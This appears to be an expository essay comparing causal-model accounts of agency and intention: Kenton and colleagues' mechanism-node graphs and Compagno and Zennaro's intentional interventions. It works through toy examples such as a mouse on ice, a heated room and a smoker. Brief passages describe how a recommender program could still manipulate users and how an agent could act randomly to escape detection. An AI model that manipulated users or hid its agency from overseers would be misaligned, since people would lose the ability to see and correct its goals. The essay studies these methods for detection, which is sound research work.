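Kenton and colleagues place a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D). There is ice on the ground, so the mouse's position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30.

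They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. The mouse passes this test:

| Chance of landing where it chose (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Gets cheese if it chooses right | Gets cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
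|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

To show these changes in a graph, they give every variable a *mechanism node*, which represents how that variable depends on its parents. The mechanism node for X contains p, the one for U contains q, and the one for D contains the mouse's policy. Each has an arrow to its own variable. Mechanism nodes resemble Dawid's regime indicators, but they can also have arrows between them. An arrow from U's mechanism to D's mechanism means the mouse changes its policy when somebody moves the cheese.

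This arrow represents the outcome's influence on the act without creating a cycle. It runs from where the cheese usually is to what the mouse usually does, rather than from the cheese's location on a particular day to the mouse's choice that day.

Such arrows also distinguish the two riflemen who followed the same rule, A = not B. The man who wants the prisoner dead changes his rule if he learns that B's rifle holds blanks, so his mechanism has an incoming arrow from the mechanism for the prisoner's death. The other man only dislikes firing at the same moment as B, so his mechanism has no such arrow.

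### Cutting a variable off from its effects

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it wants only the cheese. An experimenter can discover this by cutting variables off from their effects.

Suppose the mouse now gets cheese half the time wherever it ends up. Its position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, so it stops adapting to changes in the ice.

Now suppose the cheese is placed as before, but the ice is so slippery that the mouse ends up in the right square 75% of the time whichever way it chooses. Changing q from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces the mouse's chance of eating from 0.70 to 0.30. But the mouse has no reason to change its policy, because its choice doesn't affect where it ends up.

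Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V *terminal* if it passes two tests. V's mechanism must still respond to W's after the experimenter cuts W off from its effects, and must stop responding after the experimenter cuts V off from its effects. The arrow from the ice to the mouse's policy fails because the response disappears once position stops affecting the cheese. The arrow from the cheese to the policy passes both tests, the first one automatically, since U has no effects in the model. The full procedure is:

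1. For every pair of nodes, including mechanism nodes, hold all other nodes fixed, change one of the pair and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow.
2. Test each arrow between mechanisms by making the cuts, and mark the terminal ones.
3. Label a variable as a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal arrow, and as a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

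For the mouse, this identifies D as a decision, U as a utility and X as a chance variable.

### What the experimenter has to assume

The procedure provably gives the correct graph under five assumptions. One is the strong assumption that every agent chooses the best available policy under every intervention. Even a perfectly rational mouse can seem indifferent to changes that are too small. If p drops from 0.75 to 0.6, going right still gives a 0.58 chance of cheese, against 0.42 for going left, so the mouse does not change its policy.

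Kenton and colleagues reply that finding a decision requires much less than perfect rationality. The experimenter only needs a change that matters enough to alter the agent's policy, and the agent must be able to respond to it. But under these weaker conditions, the procedure may also label some variables as decisions when they are not. Compagno and Zennaro do not require the agent to be rational at all, so they can include agents with biases or limited computing power.

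Another assumption is that the experimenter can replace any mechanism with any function, in a way the agent can learn about. If the experimenter moves the cheese once while the mouse is already running, the mouse has no chance to adapt. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine returning the mouse to the ice many times, so it can learn from earlier rounds. Changing a mechanism means changing it in every round, while an ordinary intervention, such as pushing the mouse to the left, affects a single round after the mouse has finished learning. Measuring a policy exactly would take infinitely many rounds. With people, the experimenter can often just explain what has changed. Experiments of this kind are easy to run in software simulations, and elsewhere the procedure can serve as a thought experiment for checking an existing graph.

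Arrows between mechanisms also conflict with autonomy, the assumption that changing one equation leaves the others alone. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that autonomy does not hold for agents' policies. But their experiments still require the mouse to turn facts about ice and cheese into a policy in the same way each time. If moving the cheese also took away the mouse's appetite, the results would be misleading. So the model still assumes autonomy for whatever chooses the policy, though not for the policy itself.

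A causal graph that leaves out the arrows between mechanisms can hide an agent's influence. Everitt and colleagues had proposed to stop a recommendation program from manipulating its users' opinions by rewarding it for the clicks that a model of the user predicted, not for actual clicks. But engineers usually build such a model from data on how past users behaved. If people reacted differently to the recommended content, the predictions would change, and so would the program's policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the program can still be influencing people in a goal-directed way. The original graph has no mechanism nodes to show how engineers built the user model, so it is not enough to determine whether the proposal is safe.

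### Which part is the agent?

Suppose somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The occupant would soon stop using it on cold days, but a thermostat would keep turning it on. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. The same applies to most programs that learn by trial and error. Their policy is fixed after training and would adapt to a change in what its actions do only if somebody retrained it. On this account, the training process is an agent but the finished program generally isn't. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

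This is hard to square with the CoinRun and GPT-4 tests, which examined finished programs. When the coin moved, the program that went for it applied the same policy to a different picture rather than adopting a new policy. Ward and colleagues recognise that it is unclear how far the idea of adapting a policy applies to language models. A defender could say that a program which observes a change and responds suitably behaves as if it had chosen a new policy, and that people may often do only this. Perhaps Alice learned long ago not to water plants that have a sprinkler. But this defence covers only changes that the program can observe and has learned to handle.

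*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the 2024 definition of intent to the design of an algorithm. An outcome is intentional if the algorithm is built the way it is in order to cause that outcome. This avoids the question of whether the finished program has intentions.

The choice of variables can also change what looks like a goal. If a modeller leaves the cheese out of the mouse's graph, X has no effects in the model and passes both tests for a terminal arrow. The procedure then labels the mouse's position as a utility, as though the mouse liked the right square for itself. The number of agents can also depend on the variables chosen. One common kind of learning program has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how good they will be. A detailed graph of this program shows two agents with different goals, while a coarser graph shows only one.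 If a person and a robot assistant share a goal, the procedure wrongly identifies them as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues hope to correct this last result, but they accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the modeller includes.

The procedure can also miss an agent who benefits from being predictable. Suppose Red's action affects only Blue's utility, and Blue's action affects only Red's. Red's action cannot affect Red's own utility, but Red's policy can if Blue adjusts to it. The procedure mislabels Red's decision as a chance variable. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use this kind of influence.

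Whether the modeller uses a blank equation or a mechanism node, something has to choose the policy. For the mouse, it might be weeks of trial and error or generations of evolution; for a program, it might be a training algorithm or an engineer. Each of these changes the policy in response to results, which is much of what an agent does, but none of them appears in the graph. Alice presumably chooses her own policy. The model includes her watering and the value she places on growth, but not her comparison of 7 with 3. If she stopped making that comparison years ago and now waters out of habit, the graph is still the same, and the difference may go unnoticed until her circumstances change, for example when someone installs a sprinkler.

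## Intentional interventions: comparing the system with and without its agent

Alice's comparison of watering with not watering takes place outside her model. Compagno and Zennaro put a different comparison into the equations. They start with a model of the system as it would run without the agent, copy it, and let the agent act in the copy according to what would have happened in the original. They call this operation an intentional intervention. The original and the copy together form a structural final model, a name that recalls Aristotle's "final cause", the purpose for which something happens.

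### Two copies of the room

For the heated room, the structural final model has six variables. W, H and T describe the weather, the heater and the temperature as they would have been if the occupant had not touched the heater. W\*, H\* and T\* describe them as they were, and only these three appear in the records. Apart from a negligible amount of noise, the equations are:

- W = W\* = the background term for the weather
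- H = the background term for the heater, such as an erratic timer
- T = W + H (as before, 0 is cold, 1 is comfortable and 2 is too hot)
- H\* = 1 if T is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise
- T\* = W\* + H\*

As in the firing squad's twin model, the two copies share their background terms because both have to describe the same room on the same day. But here we observe the second copy and imagine the original, which is the reverse of what we did with the firing squad.

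In general, the modeller picks a variable X for the agent to set, an effect Y of X, and a function f. The intentional intervention, written do\*(X\* = f(y)), then takes two steps.

1. Replica: take the value y that Y would have without the agent, and update the probabilities of the background terms on Y = y. Then add a second copy of every endogenous variable and its equation, using the same background terms.
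2. Intervention: in the second copy, replace the equation for X\* with the value f(y).

Suppose the room would have been cold, so y = 0. Only bad weather with the heater off makes the room cold, so the first step determines both background terms. The second step turns the heater on, and the room is comfortable. On any single day, the occupant's act is an ordinary intervention that sets the heater to a constant. As with the onlooker who took over rifleman A's gun, the pattern appears only across many days.

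Joining the two copies creates no cycle. Neither copy contains one, and the only new arrow between their endogenous variables runs from T to H\*, so a path that enters the second copy cannot return to the first. The occupant responds to the temperature in the first copy and changes the temperature in the second, although neither variable is indexed by time.

This also helps with the rifleman who wants the prisoner dead but would rather not fire. His rule, A = not D, had no solution when the captain gave no signal. Suppose instead that D is whether the prisoner would die if A were absent and his rifle lay on the ground. The rule A\* = not D then always has a solution. If the captain signals, B kills the prisoner and A doesn't shoot; otherwise, A shoots. If B's rifle is loaded with blanks, D is always false, so A shoots every time, which the rule A = not B failed to predict. Likewise, the occupant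 leaves the heater off on bad days once the landlord's stove warms the room.

### What the agent has to know

Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows the true causal graph and acts much faster than the background terms change. The second assumption allows the copies to share those terms. If the weather changes on one day in ten after the occupant has decided whether to turn on the heater, then on those days she has either heated a room that was about to warm up anyway or left the heater off just before a cold spell.

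The operator requires the agent to know more than the graph. The input to her rule is the temperature the room would have had, which depends on the equations and background terms as well as the arrows. If the timer is erratic, she has to know what it was about to do. When explaining this assumption, Compagno and Zennaro put it more strongly, saying that it makes the outcome completely transparent to the agent.

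Compagno and Zennaro argue that when people look out of the window before turning on the heating, the weather matters only as a clue to how warm the room would be. Somebody who expects to feel cold will turn on the heater even if the sun is shining. In the graph, the weather reaches H\* only through W and T. The theory doesn't cover an occupant who misjudges the temperature, because it assumes perfect knowledge.

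Ordinary interventions and counterfactuals are limiting cases of the new operator. If f is a constant and the agent attends to no effect, the first step has nothing to update on, and the second step is do(X = x). For a counterfactual, f is again a constant, but Y is X itself, which the definition allows because every variable is its own descendant.

In the nervous rifleman example, updating on the fact that A fires and then setting A\* to false gives the prisoner a 0.1/0.6 chance of living, or about 0.17, the same figure as before. Only the interpretation differs, because in the counterfactual we imagine that A did not fire when in fact he did, while in the intentional intervention somebody stopped him when he was going to fire.

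### From reversed arrows to twin models

Compagno (2023), in *Final models*, first tried to represent goals with a single copy of the room. The model included an electricity bill, which rises when the heater runs. To show that the occupant runs the heater for the sake of the room's temperature, Compagno marked the heater as an action, do(H), and reversed the arrow between the heater and the temperature. The graph then runs from the weather to the temperature to the heater to the bill, so the heater should depend on the weather. If the occupant cares only about the bill, the arrow between the heater and the bill is reversed instead, and the heater should be independent of the weather, because she leaves it off whatever the weather to save money.

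Records can also separate goals that concern the same variable. Of the four possible combinations, each goal allows only some:

| Weather | Heater | Temperature | Goal: comfortable | Goal: never too hot | Goal: never cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | off | cold | no | yes | no |
| fine | off | comfortable | yes | yes | yes |
| bad | on | comfortable | yes | yes | yes |
| fine | on | too hot | no | no | yes |

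However, the reversed arrow cannot fully explain the heater's behavior. If the occupant succeeds in keeping the room comfortable, the temperature is the same every day, so a heater that is on some days and off on others cannot be a function of it. The twin model avoids this problem because T varies even when T\* does not.

Compagno also gave a purely causal alternative, with one temperature before the occupant acts and another afterwards, and conceded that it allows the same two combinations as the goal of a comfortable room does. Compagno objected that such a model treats the warm room and the higher bill both as effects of the heater, and cannot identify one of them as the purpose of turning it on.

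Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, instead labelled the variables of an ordinary causal graph with *do* and *want*. A fire gives both heat and light. To test whether people light fires for the heat, we can watch their fireplaces in summer, when the rooms are already warm, and compare dark rooms with bright ones at the same temperature. The paper also takes from von Wright the idea that every action has a "counterfactual element". To say that somebody murdered a man is to contrast his death with the fact that he would otherwise still be alive. The twin model represents this contrast with separate variables.

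### Detecting an occupant

Compagno and Zennaro tested whether an investigator can tell from the records if anyone is in the room. They simulated 10,000 records without an occupant and 10,000 with one. The weather was fine half the time, and the heater ran half the time without intervention. They tested for dependence between the two with a Fisher z-test, which checks whether a correlation is larger than chance would be likely to produce, at the usual 5% threshold. The weather and the heater were dependent only when the occupant was present, which matches the graph's prediction that they are independent without her.

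The structural final model explains the dependence by a path between the two observed variables:

H\* ← T ← W ← background term for the weather → W\*

The path contains no collider, so nothing blocks it. The correlation between W\* and H\* should be about −0.58 according to the published equations, or about 66 standard errors from zero in a sample of this size.

In an appendix, Compagno and Zennaro list H\* and W\* as *independent* in the final graph. This must be a misprint, because they use the same path in their proof for the general case to show that the two variables are dependent. They also conclude from the simulation that the final graph agrees with the data, which it would not if the two were independent in it.

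In general, an agent who sets one cause of a collider in response to the collider makes its causes depend on each other, although they are independent in the original graph. Compagno and Zennaro suggest that this violation of independence is sufficient to reveal an intentional intervention, but that its absence doesn't rule one out.

Compagno and Zennaro give three examples of agents who could escape notice. One might set the heater at random, perhaps to hide. This creates no dependence, though it may change how often the heater runs. In their simulation, an occupant who tossed a fair coin would not change even that. Another agent might do exactly what the system would have done by itself, and a third might hold a variable at the only value it ever takes. They compare such cases to an old puzzle about an anaesthetised arm that drops and an arm that its owner lowers at the same speed. The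 miser could also escape notice, because her heater never runs and is therefore independent of the weather, though its never running may look suspicious.

### A heater that would have run anyway

The simulated occupant is not very good at keeping the room comfortable. Compagno and Zennaro do not work out how often she succeeds, but their equations give four equally likely cases:

| Weather | Heater without her | Temperature without her | Heater with her | Temperature with her |
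|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | off | cold | on | comfortable |
| bad | on | comfortable | off | cold |
| fine | off | comfortable | off | comfortable |
| fine | on | too hot | off | comfortable |

The room is cold a quarter of the time with or without her. She warms it on the days when it would have been cold, but on some other days she foresees a comfortable room, switches off the heater that would have made it comfortable, and leaves it cold. She does prevent the room from getting too hot. Her records contain exactly the combinations that Compagno's earlier table allows for somebody who wants the room never to be too hot, although her rule was to turn on the heater when the temperature is low.

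No other rule of this form can do better. In the second and third rows the room would have been comfortable without her, so a rule that takes only T as its input must give the same setting in both, but the heater has to be on in the second row and off in the third. A sensible occupant would leave the heater alone on both days, but an intentional intervention always overwrites its setting.

This problem disappears if the heater is off unless somebody turns it on. Without her, the room would then be cold on every bad day and comfortable on every fine day. Her rule corrects the bad days, and the records look like the ones Compagno and Zennaro set out to explain. Alternatively, the rule could take H as a second input and keep the heater's own setting whenever T is comfortable. That requires an agent who responds to more than one variable, which they leave for later work.

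The rifleman has the same problem if we assume that without his scheme he would obey the captain. Suppose the court gives the order and B's rifle holds blanks. A foresees a death without noticing that his own obedient shot would have caused it, so he holds his fire and the prisoner lives. The original copy therefore has to leave out everything the agent would do, even out of habit or duty. What that means is clear for a heater with a switch, but it is harder to say how a patient's diet or a country's tax rate would run with nobody in charge of it.

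### Keeping only the comfortable days

Even with a better default, the records do not prove that the room has an occupant. Suppose nobody lives there, the weather is bad on 75% of days, and an erratic timer runs the heater on half of all days, whatever the weather. A clerk throws away the record of every day on which the room was cold or too hot. The remaining records show either bad weather with the heater on (probability 0.375) or fine weather with the heater off (probability 0.125). The first kind is three times as common as the second, just as in Compagno and Zennaro's table of four records. Weather and heating are dependent in these records because the clerk selected on a collider, the room's temperature.

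*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) describes a car mechanic in a similar position. A car starts if its battery has charge and its starter works, and these two conditions are independent across all cars. But the mechanic sees only cars that fail to start. If one battery in ten is flat and one starter in ten is broken, every car in the workshop with a working starter has a flat battery, but only a tenth of those with a broken starter do. A mechanic who applied the test for agents might suspect that somebody was draining the batteries of cars with working starters.

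Hidden common causes can have the same effect. A north wind might bring the bad weather and also blow a loose switch shut. Chen and colleagues show that a modeller can represent selection by letting background terms depend on each other, with the same double-headed arrow that marks a hidden common cause. They quote Pearl's advice to assume such an arrow between any two variables by default, and to delete it only with good reason to think that a common cause and selection are both unlikely. The test for agents instead assumes that background terms are independent, though Compagno and Zennaro say that an investigator may infer an agent only if this assumption is justified, and should otherwise correct the graph. So the violation is sufficient evidence of an agent only after the investigator has ruled out selection and common causes on other grounds.

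Changing the room may not reveal that the clerk has selected the records. With the landlord's stove, the empty room is comfortable exactly when the timer leaves the heater off. Because the clerk keeps only the records from comfortable days, they all show the heater off, as they would if an occupant had decided that she no longer needed it. Counting the missing days would reveal the difference, since half of all days are gone. So would holding the room at a comfortable temperature whatever the heater did, because an occupant would leave the heater off, while the timer would still run it half the time.

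A thermostat would pass that experiment too. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller that, like a thermostat, holds a quantity steady against outside disturbances. The controller measured only that quantity, but its output had a correlation of 0.002 with the quantity and −0.999 with the disturbance. The records from the heated room show the same pattern.

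Compagno's earlier papers are more cautious than the phrase "detecting agents" suggests. In 2023, Compagno held that the method could identify an action's ends but could not answer the question "Is this an action?" The fireplace paper accepts that one could describe the room's temperature as the intended effect of a thermostat. On Compagno's view, researchers have to decide for themselves when to adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as though it had beliefs and goals. They should keep it for cases that, unlike the thermostat, have no simpler explanation.

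### Pleasure and tar

Once an investigator has decided that somebody is acting, they need to find out why. Smoking gives pleasure and leaves tar in the lungs. If both effects follow every cigarette, the investigator can't tell which one people want just by watching them smoke. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, calls this the "fundamental problem" of teleological inference, meaning inference about the ends of actions. An unintended effect that accompanies the intended one is a *confounding effect*, by analogy with a confounder, which is a confounding cause.

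Compagno's remedy is *interference*: change one of the effects and see whether people keep doing what they did. Suppose that sport makes people lose weight, which makes them fit, which makes them live longer, and that sport also wins them medals. To test whether they train in order to be fit, an investigator has to consider three sorts of alternative:

- An effect on another branch, such as medals. The investigator bans the athletes from competitions. If they keep training, medals were not the reason.
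- An effect further along, such as long life. The investigator makes them smoke and sees whether they still train.
- An effect on the way, such as weight loss. Preventing weight loss would prevent fitness as well, so the investigator blocks fitness itself, with a diet that contains no protein. If they keep training, fitness was not the reason, and weight loss may have been.

Smoking would be a poor choice for a real experiment, even apart from the ethics, because it leaves people short of breath. They might give up sport for that reason even if they never cared about living longer. Like Woodward's interventions, the interference must affect the action only through the effect being tested. The athletes also have to know about it, since a secret ban on medals would change nothing until the day of the race.

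Compagno and Zennaro simulated the smoker. In the original copy, a coin decides whether she smokes (S). With D for tar and P for pleasure, the equations are:

- D = 0.3S + noise
- P = 0.5S + 1 + noise
- S\* = 1 if P is above 1, and 0 otherwise

Both noise terms follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Compagno and Zennaro report that removing the damage, do(D = 0), leaves her smoking unchanged, but removing the pleasure, do(P = 0), changes it substantially. They conclude that she smokes for pleasure.

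The equations imply that, in the original copy, P is above 1 with probability 0.5 if she doesn't smoke and about 0.69 if she does, so S\* is 1 with probability 0.60. Setting D to 0 has no effect on P, so the probability that S\* is 1 stays at 0.60. Setting P to 0 puts it below the threshold, so she never smokes.

Compagno and Zennaro prove that this procedure works whenever an action has several separate effects and the agent responds to one of them. The number of experiments grows quickly when there are many effects, or combinations of effects, to consider. They leave more efficient methods, and methods that use only observational data, to future work.

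### Responding to an effect and aiming at it

The smoker's rule is odd if she wants pleasure. She smokes when she would have felt good anyway and abstains when she would not. The occupant did the reverse, heating the room when it would have been cold. We can give the smoker the opposite rule, so that she smokes only if P is below 1, and repeat the calculation:

| Experiment | Probability of smoking, original rule | Probability of smoking, opposite rule |
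|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| do(D = 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| do(P = 0) | 0 | 1 |
| do(P = 2) | 1 | 0 |

Both smokers respond to pleasure and not to tar, so the test has the same result for both. But the original rule raises average pleasure from 1.25 to about 1.30, while the opposite rule lowers it to about 1.20. Smoking every time would give an average of 1.5.

The last row is also a problem for the original rule. Cigarettes no longer affect the smoker's pleasure once the experimenter fixes it, whether at 0 or at 2, so someone who smoked for pleasure would have no reason to smoke in either case. The simulated smoker stops when it is fixed at 0 but smokes every time when it is fixed at 2, because her rule depends on how much pleasure she would have had, not on whether a cigarette would add to it.

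Suppose a smoker simply wants as much pleasure as possible. Each cigarette adds 0.5, so she always smokes, and her f is the constant 1. By Compagno and Zennaro's result, a constant f is an ordinary intervention by an agent with no goal. Under do(P = 0), she still smokes according to the equations, so the test detects no intention even though she clearly has one.

Compagno and Zennaro leave f free because they want to discover what people do, not what a rational person would do. They accept that they might find somebody who smokes in order to damage her lungs. That is a good reason to allow strange goals, but a free f also allows responses that serve no goal. Their formal statement of goal-directedness requires the agent to maximise the probability of some state of the system, but the definition of the operator doesn't impose this requirement.

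The difference matters when the system changes, as with the rewired heater that cools the room. That heater still affects the temperature, so the operator still applies. The rule "on if T is below 0.5" then makes a cold room colder, as a thermostat would.

A modeller could require f to bring T\* as close as possible to a stated target, and recompute f whenever the equations change. The occupant would then leave the rewired heater off. This makes the operator more like the models with utilities, and the modeller has to propose a goal before testing for it. Compagno already recommends this. Someone hit by a driver cannot directly test why the driver did it, but can collect evidence on whether the driver wanted to kill.
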